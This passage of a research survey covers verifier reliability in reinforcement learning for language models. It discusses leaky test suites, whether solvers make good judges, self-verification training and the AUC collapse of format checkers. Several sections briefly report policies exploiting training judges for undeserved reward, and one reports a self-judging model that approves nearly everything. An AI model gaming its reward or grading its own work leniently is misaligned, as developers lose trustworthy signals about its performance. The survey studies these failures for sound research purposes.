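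Natural errors can be harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies from three model families using incomplete tests that accepted some faulty programs. The share of false positives did not grow during training, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on held-out problems was almost unchanged. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a few tasks that a check before training could identify. No single trick passed all the tests, so the policy had little to learn from any one gap.

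An imperfect verifier is most likely to be good enough when two conditions hold. It rewards right outputs clearly more often than wrong ones, and no feature that the policy can easily produce earns undeserved reward across many problems. A fixed test set can check the first condition, but it provides little evidence about the second unless it includes the outputs that the policy will learn to write.

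### What to measure during training

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on their survey. Its main recommendations are to:

- report false positives and false negatives separately, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training
- attack model-based verifiers deliberately and report how often they fail
- track a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and report the final checkpoint as well as the best one
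- repeat runs with different random seeds and more than one family of models
- include a run with random rewards
- give the verifier's exact version and settings

The run with random rewards checks whether scores would rise even without accurate rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, so an improvement on that model and benchmark is poor evidence that a verifier works. Verifier settings also matter, since four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers.

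*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a trusted reward during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger judge's scores were rising too, so this method would have missed the refusals, which were found by reading the outputs.

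## Whether better problem solvers are better judges

Developers who have no answer key often use the strongest model available to judge solutions. According to *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), this practice assumes that a model that solves problems well also judges solutions well.

In experiments, better problem solvers give more accurate verdicts on average, but solving skill predicts judging skill less well on very easy and very hard problems. Better solvers also gain no more than weaker ones from checking their own answers. A judge without a reference answer may have to solve the problem before it can check a solution, which would limit its judging skill to its solving skill. But checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model might be able to judge a much better solver.

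### When checking is easier than solving

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives examples where checking a solution is easier than finding one, about as hard, or harder. Solving a Sudoku takes a lot of trial and error, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. A diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

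Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Tasks are best suited to this when people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast and works on many solutions at once, and the score closely reflects degrees of quality. As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with the easy ones.

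Verifier's law is about tasks and does not imply that a language model will verify them well. A competition problem is easy to check with an answer key because someone has already solved it. A judge without the key has to solve the problem itself or find a shortcut for checking the answer.

Across nine tasks, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of maths problems, which offer a shortcut for checking or rely on mathematical reasoning. Verifiers were also more accurate relative to solvers on these tasks than on the others, which included matrix multiplication and several tests of knowledge. A judge can check a Sudoku grid row by row, but checking a matrix product mostly means multiplying the matrices again, and checking a fact requires knowing it. Lu and colleagues report that *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar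 contrast when models judged their own solutions. Those models could improve their answers to Sudoku but not to factual questions.

### Judges that solve the problem first

Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts a solution only if its answer matches. Let s be the chance that the judge finds the right answer when the solver did, and c the chance that it makes the same mistake as the solver when the solver was wrong. The judge then accepts a share s of right answers and rejects a share 1 − c of wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares:

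balanced accuracy = (s + 1 − c) ÷ 2

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. When a problem has many possible answers, two models rarely make the same mistake by chance, so c, the probability that they do, is small. A judge that solves 60% of problems (s = 60%) then has a balanced accuracy of about 80%, and every two-point increase in s raises balanced accuracy by one point.

On multiple-choice questions, this kind of judge can do worse than guessing. If it always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every right answer. It also accepts about half of the wrong ones, because with only two wrong options it often picks the same one as the solver. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 44% if there were ten options. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers scored below 50% on hard logical reasoning questions, some of which had three options, but not on harder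 knowledge questions with ten.

Real judges only partly work this way. In the same experiments, GPT-4o rejected more correct answers as problems became harder. An automatic check of its explanations found that 39% of these wrong rejections on hard problems involved a mistake in GPT-4o's own attempt to solve the problem. The rest presumably had other causes, unless the check missed some mistakes.

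*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge depends on knowing the answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered the questions, and experts marked the answers. Five of the models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

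The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts on questions it had answered correctly itself and on those it had not. The measure is Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Had answered correctly, no reference | Had answered wrongly, no reference | Had answered correctly, expert reference | Had answered wrongly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
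| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with the experts more on questions it had answered correctly. Not knowing the answer was probably the main cause, rather than some questions being hard both to answer and to judge, because giving judges an expert's answer restored most of the agreement on the questions they had failed.

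A judge's own unchecked answer is no substitute for an expert's as a reference. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its agreement on the questions it had failed fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Wrong references also led judges to reject right answers. The reference's correctness mattered most, since answers that GPT-4o wrote and experts confirmed worked nearly as well as the experts' own. Model-written references need this confirmation, because 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

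### Ranking models as solvers and as judges

Krumdick and colleagues show that a given model judges best on the questions it can answer. Finding out whether better solvers are better judges overall requires comparing different models.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared how well four models from 2024 solved problems with how well they judged answers. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on only some attempts. They paired right answers with wrong ones to make 350 pairs. Each model solved the questions and judged the pairs.

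| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, maths | Judging, maths | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 57% | 63% | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

The models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, which supports a link, but four models are too few to establish how strong it is. The similar percentages mean little because guessing earns different scores on the two tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%.

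All four models scored higher as judges than as solvers in maths, but lower in coding. This fits Wei's point that understanding someone else's program can take as much work as writing one. The link between solving and judging is weaker within a subject. GPT-4o was the best judge of maths but the third-best solver, though there were only 56 maths pairs.

Training a model specifically to judge can also improve its accuracy. On JudgeBench, a judge that Skywork fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B scored 53%, compared with 41% for the standard instruction-tuned version of that model. This brought it close to GPT-4o, a much stronger solver, but its coding score stayed at 33%. More reasoning while judging helps too. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% at its low reasoning setting and 81% at its high one.

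An earlier paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), argued that models can produce outputs they do not understand. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing a response but worse at picking the right one from a list. Both models showed this pattern on 7. GPT-4 always found the right summary of a document when the alternatives were unrelated to it, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

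These results are compatible with a link between solving and judging, because GPT-4 could be a worse judge than people and still a better one than weaker models. The two tests also had different standards, since any acceptable written response would pass, while the multiple-choice test accepted only one answer.

### How difficulty changes the link

Zhou and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale, with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. All 15 served as both solvers and verifiers on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct solutions across all models. Each verifier then judged up to eight solutions per problem from every solver, half of them correct where possible.

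Over all problems, better solvers had higher balanced accuracy as verifiers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. When the researchers separated the problems by difficulty, the pattern changed:

- **Medium problems:** The link was strongest here, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems that models solved 40–50% of the time.
- **Hard problems:** Better solving brought little or no improvement in judging. On maths problems with an average solve rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.
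- **Easy problems:** Models with nearly the same solving accuracy could differ as judges. On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging hard problems reliably requires more solving skill than any of their models had. This is plausible, but testing it would require stronger models. On easy problems, solving accuracy is so close to 100% that it can't separate good judges from mediocre ones. The good judges may be better at finding subtle mistakes in someone else's reasoning, a skill that a model doesn't necessarily need to solve the problem itself.

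Verifiers were more likely to accept correct solutions on easier problems, as a judge that first solves the problem would be. Their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty, except that two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also rejected more wrong solutions on easier problems.

### Why strong solvers' mistakes are harder to find

The solver's strength had a much larger effect on whether verifiers detected wrong solutions. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B.

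Zhou and colleagues compared solvers only on problems where every solver had given at least one wrong solution, so the drop isn't simply because stronger solvers fail on harder problems. The figures are for one verifier from the same model family as Qwen3-32B, which may have made the drop larger. But nearly every verifier rejected fewer wrong solutions from stronger solvers, in all three subject areas.

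When a verifier detects only 17% of wrong solutions, its acceptance is very weak evidence that a solution is right. Even if it accepted every right solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is right by only 1.2, compared with about 3 for Llama's solutions.

Wrong solutions from stronger solvers contain fewer obvious mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found this by having GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic errors in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. A strong solver's wrong solution is more likely to overlook a case early on and then stay consistent, which leaves the verifier no visible sign of the error.

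Filtering solutions with a verifier can bring a weaker solver's accuracy close to a stronger one's. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points. This was one of the more favourable cases. Across all problems, filtering mostly closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver.

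Using a better judge helped least when the solver was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard. In those cases, GPT-4o helped little more than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither judge improved accuracy by more than about 10 points.

A verifier's accuracy can still be a useful guide if developers measure it on the outputs of the solver they plan to use. Zhou and colleagues measured two verifiers' balanced accuracy on sample solutions from three sizes of Gemma2. Choosing the size whose solutions the verifier judged most accurately gave consistently good results for the amount of computing used. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, this meant choosing the 2-billion-parameter model for easy problems, the 9-billion model for medium ones and the 27-billion model for hard ones.

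The main trends also held for Qwen3-235B, a larger open model from 2025. This work did not test whether they hold for the frontier models of late 2026, which solve far more of these problems.

### Judging its own solutions

A strong model judging its own work has to catch mistakes that are hard to detect and that it is prone to make. If it always gave the same answer to a problem and accepted any solution with that answer, it would accept all its solutions, right or wrong. Both s and c would then be 100%, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

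Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. The comparison uses 21 of the study's 37 models, those that developers had post-trained to follow instructions or to reason. These 21 came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

| | Own solutions | Same family | Other families |
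|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy, as the verifier's solving accuracy rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| False positive rate, as the verifier's solving accuracy rises | Rises | Rises | Falls slightly |
| Verifier gain | Smallest; does not grow with solving accuracy | Slightly larger | Largest |

When models judge their own solutions, rising verdict accuracy is weak evidence of judging skill. A model that accepts everything it writes has a verdict accuracy equal to its solving accuracy, so the two rise together even if it has no judging skill. But its precision also equals its solving accuracy, so its verifier gain is zero. The problem is much smaller when models judge across families, because different verifiers then judge largely the same set of solvers.

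Lu and colleagues also checked whether verifier gain, which assumes unlimited resampling, predicts the actual gain from a few attempts. They took the three smallest models from each family and tried all 144 pairings of solver and verifier. The solver drew up to ten solutions and stopped when the verifier accepted one. If the verifier rejected all ten, the system kept the last. Predicted and actual gains agreed well, and more closely with ten attempts than with three. None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the check does not cover the largest models in the study.

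### Bias towards similar solutions

Lu and colleagues suggest that verifiers favour solutions that resemble their own. To test this, they converted solutions into lists of numbers with a text-embedding model and measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were.

Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions and had lower verifier gain when the solver's writing was more similar to their own. Across 24 pairs from the same family, verifiers also accepted more wrong solutions when the writing was more similar, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A different measure of similarity, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text, gave similar results.

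In the other experiments, models were also too lenient towards their own mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues report that judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written them. Giving the judges an expert's reference answer reduced this difference.

On JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 64% on pairs written by GPT-4o to 45% on pairs it wrote itself. But GPT-4o also scored lower on Claude's pairs (54%) than on its own (57%), and Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude's pairs were harder to tell apart in general. They also built each set from questions its writer answered inconsistently, which made the set especially hard for that writer. Claude's low score on its own pairs may therefore come from their difficulty as well as from any bias.

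Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a verifier that reasons differently from the solver. The similarity results support this advice, but the advantage may be smaller than the average gains for the three groups suggest, for two reasons.

One explanation is that strong solvers have less room to improve, as in the earlier example of one verifier with two solvers. When a strong model judges other families, many of the solvers are weaker than it is, so the gains from its judgments would be larger even if its error rates were the same.

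Zhou and colleagues showed that strong solvers' mistakes are harder for nearly any verifier to find. When a model judges its own solutions, the solver and the verifier get stronger together, so its false positive rate could rise even without a bias towards its own work. A fairer comparison would have verifiers of equal solving skill, some from the solver's family and some from other families, judge the same solver's wrong solutions.

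The study also counts some pairs of related models as coming from different families. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained further on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

### Whether reasoning models have already checked their work

Another explanation for the small gains is that reasoning models check their work while solving the problem and correct the mistakes they can recognise, which leaves few for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions.

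The explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for it is indirect. The four families differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything properly. A better test would prevent a single model from checking its work while solving, then measure whether a separate check helped more.

If the explanation is right, it could also reconcile these results with those of Song and colleagues, who found that the gain from self-verification grew with pre-training compute. Lu and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues studied only older families of base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or to reason. Lu and colleagues also found that the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more from self-verification than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. More pre-training may therefore improve a model's ability to recognise its mistakes, while reasoning training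 may teach it to use that ability before it answers.

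## How training a model to solve problems changes its judgments

Strong and weak solvers differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't show whether learning to solve problems makes a model a better judge. Following a single model through training is a more direct test. In the experiments so far, training a model only to solve problems has had small and inconsistent effects on its judging, while models trained only to judge have solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them.

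### Two ways to train the same model

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares two kinds of training on three Qwen2.5-Instruct models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). In generation training, the model solves maths problems and earns a reward only when its final answer matches the answer key. In verdict training, it judges its own solutions and earns a reward only when the verdict is correct. Both use GRPO, the same problems and 1,000 training steps.

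Verdict training still needs the answer key, because a program has to check which solutions are right. At each step the current model writes eight solutions to every problem in the batch, the program marks them, and the experimenters select equal numbers of right and wrong ones for the model to judge. Without this balancing, most solutions would be wrong early in training and right later on, so the model could earn most of the reward by repeating the more common verdict. The experimenters also drop any problem on which all eight solutions fail, so the model never practises judging solutions to problems it fails on every attempt.

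### Judging after generation training

Every model judged solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that none of them had trained against. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Before training | After generation training | After verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

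Generation training made the 3B model a worse judge, barely changed the 1.5B model, and improved the 7B model by nearly as much as the 3B model lost. The paper calls the overall gain from generation training marginal. That fits the average of the three models, but the 7B model gained 4.4 points, close to the 5.0 it gained from verdict training.

The paper's training curves instead track the 1.5B model's accuracy at judging its own solutions, which also did not improve during generation training. Another model's solutions give a cleaner comparison, because a model's own solutions change as it learns.

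Another test used the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own work to adjust a majority vote among 32 solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks, the verdicts lowered accuracy by 0.9 points before training and by 0.8 points after generation training. After verdict training, they raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but more than half of that gain came from solving one more problem on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

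In the same test, the 1.5B model's majority vote without the verdicts averaged 23.1% before training and 23.4% after 1,000 steps of generation training. By this measure, the training barely improved the model's solving, though majority voting can hide improvements in single answers. The model's unchanged judging is therefore little evidence of how a large improvement in solving would affect judging.

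### Solving after verdict training

Verdict training never rewards a model for solving problems, but models trained this way solved about as many problems as models given generation training. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for both kinds of training and for three schedules that combine them.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
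| Verdicts only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verdicts for 400 steps, then generation for 600 | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

The averages are similar, but the results differ on some benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the 7B model scored 18.1% after generation training and 11.7% after verdict training. Verdict training gave the better result on MATH-500, 74.7% against 70.9%.

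Verdict training also led to much shorter solutions than generation training. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens (word fragments) after verdict training and 4,458 after generation training. The 3B model used about 60% as many tokens after verdict training as after generation training, and the 1.5B model about 75%. The experimenters attribute this to better checking, which helps a model detect likely mistakes and skip unnecessary rechecks. But their comparison leaves out the untrained models, so generation training may have lengthened the solutions while verdict training barely changed them. Length could also have lowered the generation-trained 7B model's accuracy. Its solutions on AIME 2024 averaged over 7,000 tokens with a limit of 10,240, so some were probably cut off.

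A separate test supports the experimenters' explanation. They had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked each trained model to continue the solutions. After verdict training, models recovered from the mistakes much more often than the untrained model, while generation training improved recovery only marginally.

Alternating between the two kinds of training produced the best solvers at 1.5B and 7B, with gains of 2.5 and 1.4 points over generation training alone. At 3B, no combination beat verdict training alone. Starting with verdict training helped the two smaller models but left the 7B model 0.2 points below generation training, and mixing both tasks in every step lowered the 7B model's score by 1.7 points. Most of these differences are too small to rank the schedules firmly. There is stronger evidence that many or all of the solving rewards can be removed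 with little or no loss of solving accuracy.

### When checking affects the reward

Generation training does not ask for verdicts, so the reward cannot favour good ones. The situation changes when a model checks each step of its work and its verdicts influence the final answer. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied this with tiny models of 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning.)

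Each model proposes a step, marks it right or wrong, and tries again if it marked the step wrong. The models first learned to solve and check from labelled examples. They then trained with GRPO, which rewarded only a correct final answer. The table below gives the results for the 4-million-parameter model on multiplications in which the longer number has six to eight digits. J, verdict accuracy and verifier gain are calculated from the first three rows.

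| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed steps that are right | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Wrong steps accepted | 2.4% | 55.5% |
| Right steps rejected | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| J | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Verdict accuracy | 81% | 93% |
| Verifier gain per step | 22 points | 4 points |
| Problems solved without checking | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Problems solved with checking | 62.2% | 77.0% |

The model went from catching nearly every wrong step to missing more than half of them, but it also rejected almost no right ones. Verdict accuracy still rose by 12 points, because most proposed steps were now right and the model accepted nearly all of those. Its verdicts had become less informative and added less to its performance, but anyone who tracked only verdict accuracy would conclude that it had become a better checker.

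This pattern was common across the experiments. In 25 cases the false negative rate fell by more than five points, and in 20 of them the false positive rate rose. Both error rates fell together mainly on easy problems or when the model already rejected few right steps. (One sentence in the paper swaps the symbols for the two error rates, but its definitions and detailed results agree on the direction of the trade.)

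Yu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the limit on retries. They prove that with unlimited attempts, reducing either kind of error makes the final answer more accurate. But training allows only a limited number of attempts, and every rejected right step uses one up. Their formula gives about 1.67 attempts per accepted step for the model in the table before reinforcement learning and 1.07 afterwards. Accepting more steps is also much easier to learn than telling right steps from wrong ones more reliably, because a small change to the network's last layer can shift all the verdicts at once.

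They tested this by replacing the model's verdicts with correct ones, adding errors at a controlled rate, and letting the model skip checks. When 10% of right steps were rejected, the model was checking about 60% of its steps after 25 rounds of training, but it stopped checking altogether when 40% were rejected. Both settings accepted 10% of wrong steps, so the difference in false rejections was enough to decide whether the model checked its work.

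Results from these tiny models also support the finding that learning to judge can improve solving. On the same multiplications, the 1-million-parameter model solved 2.0% of problems after learning only from worked examples, and 52.7% after also learning to label steps right or wrong, even without using its checks. Extra practice probably doesn't explain the gain, because the same model solved only 2.2% when it learned a more detailed form of checking alongside the same examples. The 16-million-parameter model did not benefit from learning the simple labels, so the effect may depend on how much a model still has to learn.

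### Larger models and other subjects

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger and newer model. They gave it generation training on hard maths problems until its accuracy stopped rising, then had it revise its solutions for up to 20 rounds. Its final solutions were slightly better when it used its own feedback than when it used feedback from the model as it was before this training, so the training had made it a marginally better critic of its own work. This measure reflects both the verdicts and the quality of the advice, so it isn't directly comparable with the verdict accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models.

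Training on problem solving then continued, with the model receiving its own feedback between attempts. The reward still depended only on the final answer. Accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, while more ordinary generation training brought no improvement. Practice at using feedback can therefore improve problem solving even without a reward for correct verdicts.

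*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares generation training with joint training on solving and judging. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged its own maths solutions correctly 26.8% of the time after generation training and 74.5% after joint training. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in judging skill, because the judge had to give exactly the right one of three scores, which separated wrong answers from answers in the wrong format, and only joint training had taught the model to use this scale. The comparison shows that a model judges much less well after generation training than it could, but not that generation training makes its judging worse.

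Training a model to both solve and judge maths problems can also improve its judging in another subject. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained small Qwen2.5-Math models to solve problems and to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct. They used the probability of "Yes" to weight a vote among 512 solutions to graduate-level physics questions. Accuracy was more than 10% higher after this joint training than after training on solving alone, although both used only maths problems. Joint training also slightly improved the accuracy of single answers.

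*V₁* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Training on writing alone used all eight outputs per problem for programs, while joint training used four for programs and four for comparisons. The jointly trained model still scored higher at writing programs on all three benchmarks, by 2.7 to 8.7 points. Comparing programs the current model had just written worked better than comparing programs saved from the original model, which suggests that a judge benefits from practising on the solver's current mistakes.

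### Why judging may not follow solving

The simplest explanation is that generation training rewards solutions but not verdicts. Judging and solving use the same weights, so an update that improves solving also changes judging, but not necessarily for the better. This fits the Qwen2.5 results, in which one model got worse at judging, one got better and one stayed the same. It also fits the large improvements from adding a reward for verdicts.

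A similar split appears when models learn facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then retrained them with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked whether each was correct. The training was supervised learning on sentences rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows that a model can change the answers it gives without a matching change in the answers it accepts.

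Another possibility is that training makes models more willing to accept solutions. This can raise or lower verdict accuracy without changing their ability to tell right from wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and training raises these rates to 80% and 60%. If 70% of the test solutions are right, its accuracy rises from 64% to 68%. If only 30% are right, it falls from 56% to 52%. Accuracy changed by similar amounts in the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models. But all three models judged solutions from the same source, so this explanation requires one of these two to have become more lenient and the other stricter. Separate false positive and false negative rates would settle this, but the published table gives only overall accuracy.

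The evidence that training makes a model a more lenient judge is strongest when the model is rewarded for accepting answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions, using the model's own current verdicts as the reward. The model could raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving more of them. Its score on an independent, rule-based test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which Dash and colleagues attribute to the model approving almost everything. When a frozen copy of the original model did the judging, the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. Ordinary generation training with an answer key doesn't reward leniency in this way, so this result alone can't explain what happened to the Qwen2.5 models.

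Forgetting could explain the 3B model's loss, since it trained for 1,000 steps without giving verdicts, but the experiments on invented facts give some reason for doubt. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Part of that difference comes from the tests, because guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question and almost nothing on an open one. Generation training also exercises solving but not judging, so judging could still be the skill that fades. Brief verdict training would help to test this. If the 3B model had only forgotten how to judge, it should recover its original accuracy faster than an untrained model could gain the same number of points.

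Finally, training may improve checking within a solution without improving separate verdicts, as Lu and colleagues suggested for reasoning models. *S²R* (2025) found that models asked to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again and compare results. A model that verifies this way should get better at judging answers to problems it has newly learned to solve, which could explain the 7B model's gain. But in the test with planted mistakes, generation training barely improved the Qwen2.5 models' ability to correct errors while solving, which is evidence against improved checking within a solution for those models. Such an improvement remains more plausible for models that have learned to reason at length and check themselves as they do so.

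## Why a verifier can score worse as the policy improves

When a frozen verifier's AUC falls over the course of training, there are three main possible causes:

- The remaining errors are harder to detect, as strong solvers' mistakes were for nearly every verifier.
- The mix of errors has changed, as when the GSM8K policy learned the required format and left the format checker few errors to find.
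- The verifier is unreliable on new kinds of output, including any that the policy has learned to write because they earn undeserved reward.

A more capable verifier could help with harder errors, and retraining the verifier on the policy's recent outputs could help with unfamiliar ones. If only the mix of errors has changed, the verifier doesn't need fixing, and retraining it can do harm.

### A checker that covers one condition

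Cieślak and Łubiński analyse tasks where success requires two conditions, F and M. In their GSM8K experiment, F means the answer is in the required format and M means it is right. The checker, one component of the verifier, scores only F. But the developer audits it by measuring how well its scores separate outputs that meet both conditions from all other outputs of the current policy.

Let q be the share of failures that already satisfy F and so fail only M. AUC compares random successes with random failures. A random failure violates F with probability 1 − q and satisfies it with probability q, so the AUC splits into two parts:

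AUC = (1 − q) × own-failure separation + q × cross separation

Own-failure separation is the chance that a success scores above an output that violates F. Cross separation is the chance that a success scores above an output that satisfies F but fails M. Ties count as half in both.

A perfect checker of F gives the same score to every output that satisfies F. Its own-failure separation is 1, and its cross separation is ½ because every comparison is a tie. This gives

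AUC of a perfect checker = (1 − q) + q ÷ 2 = 1 − q ÷ 2

Suppose that 80 of every 100 failures are in the wrong format at the start of training. Then q is 0.2 and the perfect checker's AUC is 0.90. If only 10 of every 100 are in the wrong format at the end, q is 0.9 and the AUC falls to 0.55, even though the checker still detects every format error.

The value of q rises when the policy masters F faster than M. Over a whole set of outputs,

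q = (share satisfying F − success rate) ÷ (1 − success rate)

On GSM8K, 42% of the untrained policy's outputs were in the right format, and 30% had both the right format and the right answer. The share of failures that were in the right format, q, was therefore 0.12 ÷ 0.70 = 0.17. After DPO training, 98% of outputs were in the right format and 65% had both, so q rose to 0.33 ÷ 0.35 = 0.94. The share of right answers in any format rose only from 60% to 65%, so training had mainly taught the policy the format.

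In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B designed engines. F required a feasible design, for example one that a 3D printer could build, and M required a mass close to a given budget. The table shows both experiments, with q calculated for each problem and then averaged.

| | Engines, before training | Engines, after | GSM8K, before training | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that satisfy F | 26% | 87% | 42% | 98% |
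| Full successes | 2.6% | 9.5% | 30% | 65% |
| q | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Own-failure separation | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cross separation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Checker's AUC | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Perfect checker's AUC | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

Both checkers' scores fell almost to chance, but a perfect checker's score would have fallen nearly as far. Cieślak and Łubiński call this on-policy audit collapse.

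The low AUC does show that the checker has become less useful for selecting among this policy's outputs. On the untrained policy's engine designs, choosing by predicted mass alone achieved 50% of the improvement possible with perfect best-of-16 selection. Filtering out infeasible designs before choosing raised this to 71%. On the trained policy's designs, the filter raised it only from 93% to 94%, because few infeasible designs were left to remove. But a developer who discarded the checker would need it again if a new policy or a new kind of request produced more infeasible designs.

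### What a low score leaves open

Since cross separation must lie between 0 and 1, the overall AUC restricts own-failure separation to between (AUC − q) ÷ (1 − q) and AUC ÷ (1 − q). Own-failure separation must also lie between 0 and 1. With a q of 0.2 and an AUC of 0.90, own-failure separation is at least 0.875. With a q of 0.9 and an AUC of 0.55, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the audit provides no information about how well the checker recognises violations of F, even if the developer knows q exactly. This happens whenever q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 − AUC.

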